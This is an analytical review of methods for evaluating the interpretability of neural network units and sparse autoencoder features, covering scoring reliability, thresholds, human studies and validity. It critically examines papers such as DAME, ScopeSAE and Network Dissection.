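Features that are rarely active create a further problem for the judge. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a polysemantic feature that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, and is active on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens contains no active tokens about 90% of the time. The correct prediction for every token is then "inactive", so the explanation "mentions of Socrates" gets every answer right, as does an unrelated explanation such as "mentions of turnips". A feature that is active almost everywhere has the opposite problem, because the sample may contain no inactive tokens to reveal false predictions of activity.

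Evaluators can add strongly activating texts to the sample, as many versions of detection do. The sample then contains positive cases, but they may all be of one kind. If Socrates produces higher activations than Los Angeles, all the chosen texts may be about Socrates, in which case the incomplete explanation passes again.

Zhang and Wang also object to predicting activations on a scale that ends at the feature's maximum. With ten equal steps and a maximum of 10, activations of 1 and 9 fall in widely separated steps. A single outlier of 100 stretches the scale so that both fall in the same step, and the judge no longer has to tell them apart.

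Their alternative is called DAME, for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. Each question works as follows:

1. Divide the texts into low, medium and high activation by quantiles of the feature's own activations.
2. Draw one text from each group and show the three to the judge with the explanation, but without the activations.
3. Ask the judge to rank them, and count the answer as correct only if the whole order is right.

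Three texts have six possible orders, so random guessing is correct 16.7% of the time. Every question includes a strong activation, even when the feature is rare, and a single outlier cannot distort the groups. However, if the quantiles for a rare feature included all the tokens with zero activation, the low and medium groups would be identical.

In a check on 80 artificial features, the researchers compared the correct explanation with one that swapped strong and medium activations. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, prediction on a fixed scale did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring for at most 22. Yes-or-no scoring was bound to do badly because the swap doesn't change which inputs should activate the feature. DAME's ranking is better only if an explanation should also describe how strongly the feature activates, which many explanations aren't meant to do.

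### Which features count in the average

The other half of DAME concerns the step from single features to a whole autoencoder. Most evaluations draw features at random and average their scores, so that every feature counts equally. Zhang and Wang point out that this is a choice, and that activity is very unevenly shared. They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of all activation there:

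ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input. If three features are active, with values 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Across the autoencoders studied, the ten most often active features typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some autoencoders they supplied more than 30%. A plain average over a dictionary of 65,536 features counts every feature equally, so these ten get 0.015% of the weight.

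The two ways of counting can diverge substantially, as in a hypothetical autoencoder with 1,000 features. The 100 most dominant features supply 60% of the activation and score 0.4, while the other 900 score 0.8.

- Counting each feature equally gives 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.76.
- Counting each feature by its dominance gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56.

Both figures are correct. The first applies to a feature picked at random from the dictionary, and the second is the one to expect for the features active on a given token, since those are mostly the dominant ones.

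DAME ranks features by their average dominance, divides them into four equal groups and samples from each to compare the groups. Dominance is not part of a feature's score. Zhang and Wang did this for more than 600 autoencoders of seven designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. The table shows the share of rankings that the judge got entirely right.

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant quarter minus the average of the rest |
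|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 72.3% | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% | +1.7 |

Overall, the judge ranked 61.8% of the triples correctly for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The dominant quarter did worse in 65% of the autoencoders. The differences for Gated and JumpReLU are not statistically significant, and Zhang and Wang suspect that their training settings left too many features active at once in these two designs.

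The finding held when the researchers asked for longer explanations, compared only features that are active equally often, or combined two explainers with two judges. But the effect is small. The plain average over the four quarters is about 63.5%, and scoring only the dominant quarter would lower the result by less than two percentage points, compared with more than four for BatchTopK. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures a share of activation, and the output may depend heavily on a feature that is rarely strong.

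Dominant features also tend to have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang treat two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which are what the features add back to the layer, exceeds 0.7. They link all such pairs and divide each quarter's share of the link ends by its share of the active features. For the most dominant quarter, the median ratio was 1.64, which is what a quarter with 25% of the active features and 41% of the link ends would have. The ratio exceeded 1 in 71.5% of autoencoders.

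One pair of features from Pythia-160M shows why scores for single features do not reveal this. The first is active on "the", the second on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". In the researchers' sample they were active 316 and 57 times, but together only 7 times, so their IoU is 7/366 = 0.019. Any judge would treat them as two different features, each with a clear explanation. But their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the layer on prompts where neither feature was active raised the network's preference for the same next token by about the same amount. An average over features counts the pair as two successes for the autoencoder. Network Dissection's count of unique detectors gave some protection against this kind of double counting.

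### Removing features before the average

An average score also depends on which features are excluded before scoring. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) compare a new kind of autoencoder with several others, each with 16,384 features. They run 10 million tokens through each and keep the features that activate above 15 in at least four contexts. ScopeSAE retains 5,319 features, compared with 2,916 for a standard TopK autoencoder and 2,784 for a third design, RouteSAE. GPT-4o then rates 100 features per method, apparently drawn from those retained, on a scale from 1 to 5. ScopeSAE averages 4.44, RouteSAE 4.25 and TopK 4.15.

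Zeng and colleagues call the retained features "interpretable" before any person or model has judged whether they can be interpreted. The filter selects features that are sometimes strongly active. Of ScopeSAE's features, 99.8% are active at least once, but only 32% pass the filter. If the rating of 4.44 covers only the features that pass, it doesn't measure the other 68%. If those averaged 2.5, the rating for the whole dictionary would be about 3.1.

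A cut-off of 15 also depends on the scale of the activations, which is partly arbitrary. Doubling all of an autoencoder's activations and halving the length of its decoder directions doesn't change the reconstruction, but an activation of 8 becomes 16 and passes the cut-off. Unless training fixes the length of the decoder directions and every method's input has the same scale, the difference between 5,319 and 2,916 could reflect scale as well as features. A cut-off that selects a fixed share of each feature's activations, as in Network Dissection, would avoid this problem.

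Milder filters also remove many features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) found that requiring ten texts that activate a feature excluded 51% of the features sampled from Apertus-8B, a language model. The excluded features are the rarest, and random samples also work worst for them. A paper that reports only an average over the remaining features therefore leaves out the hardest cases, which would score badly.

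### Scoring the same feature twice

Even when the features are fixed and unfiltered, a feature's score may change if someone repeats the procedure with other texts or another explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for Apertus-8B and Pythia-160M, using about 250 features for each test. They varied, one at a time, the text collection (four of them, including Wikipedia and computer code), the random draw of activating texts from a collection, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), and the wording of the explanation. Gemini Flash was always the judge.

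They scored each feature by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the judge rates how well each text fits the explanation, and the score is high if the texts that fit are also the ones with the highest activations. They then computed the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

where the variance within a feature is how much its score moves when the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and 0 means that the differences between features on any one run are noise. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

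| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The second row is the most worrying, because a different draw from the same collection should not matter. With simulation, scores on one draw do not help predict which features will score well on the next. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features overlapped between draws about as much as two random lists of ten from 250 features, which share 0.4 features on average.

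The effect of changing the text collection is harder to interpret, because a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues address this by comparing two collections of general web text, the Pile and C4. Even between these, the lists of the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped less than chance would predict.

A low ICC does not always mean a noisy measurement. If all features were about equally well explained, the variance between them would be small, and even modest noise would push the ICC towards zero. Either way, the ranking is useless for choosing which features to study. Averaging over draws helps when the ICC is positive. The reliability of an average over k independent draws is

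k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

so for detection, reaching the 0.75 that van der Ben and colleagues call good would take 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. Most evaluations use one.

Averages over many features vary less. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections, though the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. The paper's main claim is that choices in the procedure cause more variation than the design of the autoencoder does. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounts for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. But noise that differs from feature to feature mostly cancels in an average over 250 features, whereas a difference between designs does not. A single feature's score from one draw can't be trusted, but comparisons of averages are more reliable, provided that both autoencoders are tested with the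 same texts, explainer and judge.

A different weakness of such comparisons is that the metrics disagree. On Pythia, the gap between the Matryoshka and standard designs was 0.44 standard deviations by simulation, 0.10 by purity and 0.01 by fuzzing. A researcher could therefore report a moderate difference or almost none, depending on which score they chose.

The choice of judge has received less study. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations, but two judges can produce the same distribution even if they score every feature differently. Zhang and Wang tested every combination of two explainers and two judges on six autoencoders, and dominant features still scored lower on average. This supports their comparison between groups of features but does not show that the judges give individual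 features similar scores.

Reading the explanations doesn't reveal the problem either. Van der Ben and colleagues compared explanations of the same feature written under different conditions and found them very similar in meaning, even when their scores were far apart. Two runs can therefore both produce the explanation that a feature responds to days of the week, but give it very different scores.

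## Whether a score can certify that a unit is interpretable

A score that changes from run to run cannot certify anything, but a perfectly repeatable score might not either. To get from "this unit passed" to "this unit is interpretable", one has to accept four premises:

1. The probing dataset represents the inputs that matter.
2. The metric gives right labels higher scores than wrong ones.
3. The acceptance threshold marks a match that people would accept.
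4. A unit that matches a concept is interpretable.

If any of these is false, a unit that passes may still be interpretable, but its score doesn't establish that.

### Inputs outside the probing dataset

Even a large and suitable dataset may fail to separate things that usually occur together. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, so a researcher could not tell from them whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. The label "bird" would score well but wrongly predict that the unit ignores a feather duster.

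One remedy is to generate images that contain only what activates the unit, by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the activation. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that these images helped people predict a unit's activity less than photographs did, in every network where they tested both kinds.

Altered photographs are a harder test. In his master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) studied ten neurons in the image half of a CLIP model. Each neuron separated photographs of its concept from others almost perfectly. He then added noise to the photographs, shuffled their parts, or made small changes designed to mislead the network, and kept only the images that people could still recognise. His robustness score is 1 if a neuron's average activation stays the same, and 0.5 if it halves or doubles. The ten neurons averaged 0.24, and the one for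 puppies scored 0.04.

A defender can reply that no test covers every possible input, and that a certificate need only apply to inputs like those in the dataset. That is reasonable, and the premise then holds for a network that will only ever process ordinary photographs. But anyone issuing the certificate must state which dataset they used, and the certificate no longer applies if the network receives different kinds of input.

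### Right labels and wrong labels

Oikarinen and colleagues observe that researchers have not agreed on a metric and often choose one without theoretical justification. The choice matters because a plausible formula can be badly misleading. Gale and colleagues examined a measure called class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, which compares a unit's average activation on one class, μ₁, with its average on all other images, μ₀:

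CCMAS = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀)

One unit in AlexNet's last hidden layer scored 0.94. Its average activation on its best class was therefore (1 + 0.94)/(1 − 0.94), or about 32 times its average on all other images. Yet only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to that class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and if they were equally large, the best class would account for only 32/(32 + 999), or about 3%, of the unit's total activation. Another unit in the same layer scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", so the measure barely distinguished two unrelated labels.

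The best reply is that better metrics exist. Correlation, IoU and three others passed the sanity tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, so the premise is roughly true if researchers use one of those. But these tests only show that a damaged label usually scores lower than the correct one. They don't establish where to set the acceptance threshold, the score at which a label counts as good enough.

### What people accept as a match

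Bau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the labels from Network Dissection. For each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The researchers kept only the units whose existing human-written descriptions the raters accepted. For those units, they measured how often raters accepted Network Dissection's labels, and had a second group judge the human-written descriptions again.

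| AlexNet layer | Units selected | Human descriptions accepted again | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

People did not fully agree with other people's descriptions, so the 71% acceptance rate in the fifth layer is better than it looks. However, the percentages exclude units that people could not describe. If raters had rejected every label for those units, the acceptance rate would have been about 54% for the whole fifth layer and 22% for the first.

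The ratings also can't justify the threshold of 0.04, because Bau and colleagues do not report them separately for units with high and low IoU. Raters saw only the regions that activated a unit most, so they could not notice when the unit failed to respond to a concept.

Gale and colleagues looked for such misses and for false alarms. They took the units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors in three networks and recorded their activations on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses.

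| Network | Bus units | IoU | Buses among each unit's 100 top images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 7 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 8 to 53 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 17 | 0.04 to 0.17 | 0 to 41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects | 25 | 0.04 to 0.11 | 0 to 58 |

A random set of 100 images would contain a bus about a quarter of the time, so the best of these units clearly respond to buses or to something that accompanies them. But even for the best unit, 42 of the top 100 images contained no bus. In VGG-16, units with higher IoU generally had more buses among their top images. This pattern did not hold in the GoogLeNet trained on objects, where the unit with the highest IoU had no buses in its top 100, while one with an IoU of 0.05 had 33.

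The verdict also depends on whether people count how many of a unit's top images show a concept or how many images of the concept activate the unit. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated one AlexNet unit, 59 (98%) showed Monarch butterflies. Zhou and colleagues would have called this unit a butterfly detector in 2014, when their cut-off was 75%. But Gale and colleagues had 1,241 Monarch images. Only 5% of them pass a threshold that admits just the top 60 images, and 72 did not activate the unit at all.

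Lowering the threshold catches more Monarchs but adds false alarms. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the share of Monarchs above it plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The unit's informedness was 0.82, but they report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs.

These two figures are slightly inconsistent. With 72 Monarchs at zero, at most 94% of Monarchs can be above the threshold. With an informedness of 0.82, at most 12% of the other images can then be above it. These limits correspond to about 88,000 false alarms and 1,169 Monarchs, so at most 98.7% of the images above the threshold are false alarms.

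The false-alarm share depends on how rare Monarchs are. They made up fewer than 2 in every 1,000 images. If half the images had shown Monarchs, the same unit with the same threshold would have had a false-alarm share of about 11%. A high share is therefore a good reason not to use the unit to find Monarchs in a large collection, but it is a poor measure of how well the unit separates Monarchs from other images.

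People's standards also depend on the question they are asked. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers 100 generated images for each AlexNet unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. A shared colour or texture did not count. In the fifth layer, only 4.3% of units got a "yes" from at least 80% of volunteers, compared with 59.3% of output units. In the ratings by Bau and colleagues, where any phrase could count as a description, 76% of the fifth layer's units qualified. The two studies also used differently trained versions of AlexNet and different images, so the question explains only part of the gap.

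### Predicting which image activates a unit

Zimmermann and colleagues avoided asking for labels and tested whether people could predict a unit's activity. Each trial worked as follows:

1. Show nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least.
2. Show two new images, one from each extreme.
3. Ask which of the two belongs with the strongly activating images.

The study tested 767 units from nine image networks, with about 30 people per unit. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, where guessing gives 50%. When the examples were photographs, every network averaged about 80%, and none of the newer ones scored higher than GoogLeNet.

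The researchers made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test images with images at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, while leaving the examples unchanged. Accuracy dropped sharply, and fell nearly to chance when the examples were generated images. A unit that was easy to predict in the first version was not necessarily easy to predict in the harder one. The researchers checked whether the new test images might belong to a separate cluster of activations, which would have made the task unfair, but found that the activations tapered off smoothly.

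The human scores are also too imprecise to certify that a single unit is interpretable. If 24 of 30 people answer correctly, the score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 94%.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), a model takes the place of the participants. The method needs no concept set, and works like this:

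1. Use DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look, to compare each test image with the 18 examples.
2. For each test image, subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating examples from its average similarity to the strongly activating ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the test image that really activates the unit and Δ₋ for the other.
3. Estimate the probability of a correct answer as p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly p reacts to the difference.
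4. Average p over 20 trials.

The paper gives α as 0.16, but with similarities between −1 and 1 the formula could never give a score above 0.66, so the software probably divides by 0.16 instead. The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had tested. Across all the human-tested units, the automated score correlated at 0.80 with the human score. Random variation in the human answers limits this correlation to about 0.82, so there was little room for improvement.

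They then used the score to make new predictions. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to test them. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 on the automated score in both networks, and the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 and 0.59. The human results were close to these values.

This is much better evidence than exists for the IoU threshold, because it comes directly from people's answers. Researchers could calibrate IoU similarly by having people rate labels across the whole range of scores and setting the threshold where, say, 90% of labels are acceptable, but none of the studies above did this. A single calibrated threshold would still treat large and small concepts differently, because a concept's size limits the IoU it can reach.

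### Selectivity, prediction and causal role

A unit can be interpretable in several senses. It may be selective, meaning that its activity closely follows a concept. People may be able to predict when it will be active, or they may know its causal role, meaning how changing the unit affects the network's output. A match with a concept is direct evidence only that the unit is selective.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation by how much it improves people's predictions:

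utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people would otherwise guess at random, 80% accuracy in the two-image task corresponds to a utility of 0.3. But participants can succeed without a concept label by matching images that look alike, even if they can't name what the images have in common. Having a label also doesn't guarantee that they will predict well.

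Bocini measured all three qualities for his ten CLIP neurons. Selectivity is roughly the chance that a picture of the concept activates the neuron more than another picture does. For recognition, people looked at pictures that activate the neuron, including altered and generated ones, and typed what they saw. For causal effect, he set the neuron's activations to zero or doubled them, and measured how far the network's output moved. Six of the neurons scored as follows:

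| Neuron | Selectivity | Recognition | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Raised hand | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Australia | 1.000 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The ten neurons have almost identical selectivity, but their recognition and causal effect vary widely. The rank correlation between recognition and causal effect is about −0.14, so neither is a good predictor of the other. However, Bocini chose the neurons for their high selectivity, and a sample that included less selective ones might show a relationship. His causal measure also counts any change in the output, even one unrelated to fire or mushrooms.

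Under Freiesleben's definition, a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or manipulating it changes how the network uses the concept. Network Dissection tests only the first condition.

For the second, Freiesleben cites a 2018 follow-up by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who removed units and measured the network's accuracy. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on individual classes fell by around 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably reduce its ability to detect airplanes only slightly. This doesn't follow, because units can replace one another. If a network recognised an airplane whenever at least one of 37 units was active, removing one would change nothing, but removing all of them would stop it recognising airplanes.

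According to Gale and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues (2018) found further evidence against a causal role. Units with high CCMAS scores were not especially important to a network's performance, and Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading. But a unit can be important to one class and barely affect overall accuracy. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, reducing accuracy on one class from 80% to 40% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. CCMAS is also a poor measure of what a unit detects, as the maypole and chainsaw example showed. The 2018 follow-up looked at classes separately, and Gale and colleagues note that removing the most selective units tended to harm the corresponding categories more than others.

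Bau, Zhu and colleagues provided stronger evidence for a causal role in their 2020 study. They ranked the units of VGG-16 by how much removing each one harmed recognition of a given scene. Removing the top 20 together reduced accuracy on that scene almost to chance. A few units can therefore matter greatly, but the researchers chose these units by their effect, not their labels. They tested labels more directly in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they switched off units labelled "tree", trees disappeared from the pictures and the buildings remained.

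The concept that activates a unit may not describe what the unit does, even when it has a causal role. For example, a unit in a language model could be active on opening quotation marks and make a name more likely as the next word. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations written from activating texts often fail to capture a feature's effect on the output. Explanations based on the words that a feature makes more likely captured this effect better, and combining both kinds worked best overall. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that choosing neurons by their explanations was usually no better than choosing them at random for changing a language model's answers.

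A defender of the premise can treat causal role as a separate subject and define interpretability as a match with a human concept, as Bau and colleagues openly do. This definition makes the premise true, but it also makes the conclusion much weaker. "This unit is interpretable" would mean only that a label fits the unit's activity. It would not imply that people can predict the unit, or that editing the unit would change how the network handles the concept.

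### Reliability and construct validity

Measurement theory, which psychologists developed for tests of abilities and attitudes, distinguishes reliability from construct validity. Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. Construct validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. For example, an intelligence test that counted the letters in people's names would be reliable but not valid.

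*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) treats reliability as consistency when the data change slightly, for example through a new random split or added noise. Low reliability limits validity, because a noisy score cannot closely follow anything else. In classical test theory,

correlation between two measures ≤ √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

As the last section reported, detection scores of Pythia features had an intraclass correlation of 0.18 when only the random draw of texts changed. If that is the score's reliability, scores from a single draw could correlate at most √0.18, or 0.42, with even a perfect measure of interpretability. For Apertus, where the intraclass correlation was 0.07, the limit is 0.26.

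High reliability doesn't establish validity. Bocini averages selectivity, causal effect, robustness and recognition into one score, which had a reliability of 0.97 when he repeated the measurement with different random settings. To see whether the first three parts agree with human judgement, he compared their average with recognition. The rank correlation was only 0.33, which could easily be chance with ten neurons (p = 0.35). He points out that this average still explains about 20 percentage points more of the variance in recognition than selectivity alone does. But selectivity was nearly the same for all ten neurons, so almost any measure that varied could have predicted recognition better.

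Human judgement can also be an unreliable standard. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people rated explanations of a neural network on seven qualities, such as faithfulness and usefulness. The intraclass correlation for a single rater averaged 0.066, close to zero. The paper attributes the low correlation to raters with different expertise using the scale differently, and emphasizes that 78.4% of ratings were within one point of each other and 32.1% were identical.

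Those figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Two people choosing at random among three neighbouring points on a scale would give the same answer 33% of the time and be within one point of each other 78% of the time. People with no shared view of the explanations could therefore have produced these ratings. Asking people to predict activations is a better test, because their predictions can be checked against the unit's actual activations.

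To judge construct validity, researchers also have to decide what a score should measure. Zhang and Wang write that automated interpretability scores are meant to measure whether a feature responds to a single coherent concept. This is narrower than whether people can understand the feature, since people can understand a feature that responds to "Socrates or Los Angeles" even though that is not a single coherent concept. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) calls the evaluation of interpretability inherently subjective and notes that there is no universal consensus on metrics.

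Gale and colleagues found correlations of 0.38 between CCMAS and the share of a unit's top images in one class, and 0.14 between CCMAS and informedness. Measures of the same quality should agree more closely than that, so at least some of these must be measuring something else.

A valid score should also not depend on things outside the construct. The language-model scores that were similar for trained and random transformers fail this test if the construct is what a network has learned, but they may pass if it is only whether a feature has a clear description.

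### When a unit fails

The reverse inference, from a failing score to an uninterpretable unit, holds only if the concept set contains every concept that people might use, the annotators marked those concepts correctly, and the threshold is attainable for all of them. Earlier sections showed that each of these conditions can be false.

The ratings that Bau and colleagues collected suggest how common such errors are. Across all five layers of AlexNet, people had found an acceptable description for 882 units, and raters rejected Network Dissection's label for roughly 42% of those. A unit with a rejected label may still have a passing score, but for these units the automatic search missed a description that people had already found.

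A longer concept list would not solve the problem for units that respond to something people can recognize but have no name for, such as the units that Mu and Andreas described as following vertical rails. Measures that need no list, such as the two-image test, can catch these cases. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures of how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they contain several distinct themes. It also compares these measures with human perception in user studies.

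A low score on the two-image test isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the examples people see. In some networks, the units that people could predict from photographs partly overlapped with those they could predict from generated images, but there was no general pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of explaining units might, in theory, show that existing networks are more interpretable than their scores suggest, but they note that they used the two best-known methods.

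A combination of units may also have a clear meaning when no single unit does. For example, a network might represent "dog" by the sum of two units' activations, even though each unit is also active on many other things. Each unit would then fail an interpretability test that their sum would pass.

Finally, the range of human concepts changes. Freiesleben points out that "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. If a unit responds to a texture that nobody has noticed before, it may get a failing score because researchers have no name for that texture yet. They might later study the texture, name it and learn to recognise it.

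A unit's failure on an interpretability test is stronger evidence when other explanations for it have been ruled out. A single IoU below 0.04 is far from enough to show that a unit is uninterpretable. It is reasonable to treat the unit as uninterpretable for now if it fails with a large concept set, with formulas of several concepts and on a second dataset, and if people can't predict its activity from any kind of example.

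### Comparing without certifying

Researchers who design these scores often want only to compare layers or networks, which requires much less than certifying a single unit. Suppose layers A and B have 100 units each, of which 30 are interpretable in A and 60 in B. Suppose also that a score passes 80% of the interpretable units and mistakenly passes 20% of the others.

| | Interpretable units that pass | Other units that pass | Total |
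|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Layer B | 48 | 8 | 56 |

The totals rank the layers correctly, even though 37% of the units that pass in layer A are not interpretable. The ranking is correct only because the score has the same error rates in both layers. If the score wrongly passed half of the uninterpretable units in layer A, that layer's total would rise to 24 + 35 = 59, which is higher than the other layer's total.

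Scoring two sets of units with the same images, concepts and thresholds removes many reasons for their error rates to differ. The rotation experiment removes more by comparing a layer's units with mixtures of those same units. Error rates are more likely to differ between two unrelated networks, because the units in one may match mainly large concepts and those in the other mainly small ones.

The automated version of the two-image test had a correlation with human results of 0.80 for single units but 0.98 for averages over networks and test conditions. Averaging cancels random errors in both measures, but some of the increase may have another cause. The 14 averages include repeated tests of two networks, apparently at different levels of difficulty, and harder tests lower both the automated and human scores.

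Because the score doesn't require human participants, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel could compare all the units in 835 image networks, more than 70 million in total. They estimate that the same study with human participants would cost over a billion dollars. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). Wider layers also had higher scores, though the researchers caution that width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth.

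These useful findings about networks don't depend on whether any particular unit's score is accurate, but they do depend on what the score measures. When Zimmermann and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 through training, its average score was above chance before training began, apparently because many units responded to colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy to predict, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

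They hope that developers will eventually train networks to score well. If their explanation is right, a network could raise its score by keeping its colour detectors. People would then find its units easier to predict, but they would not understand any better how it recognises a fish.
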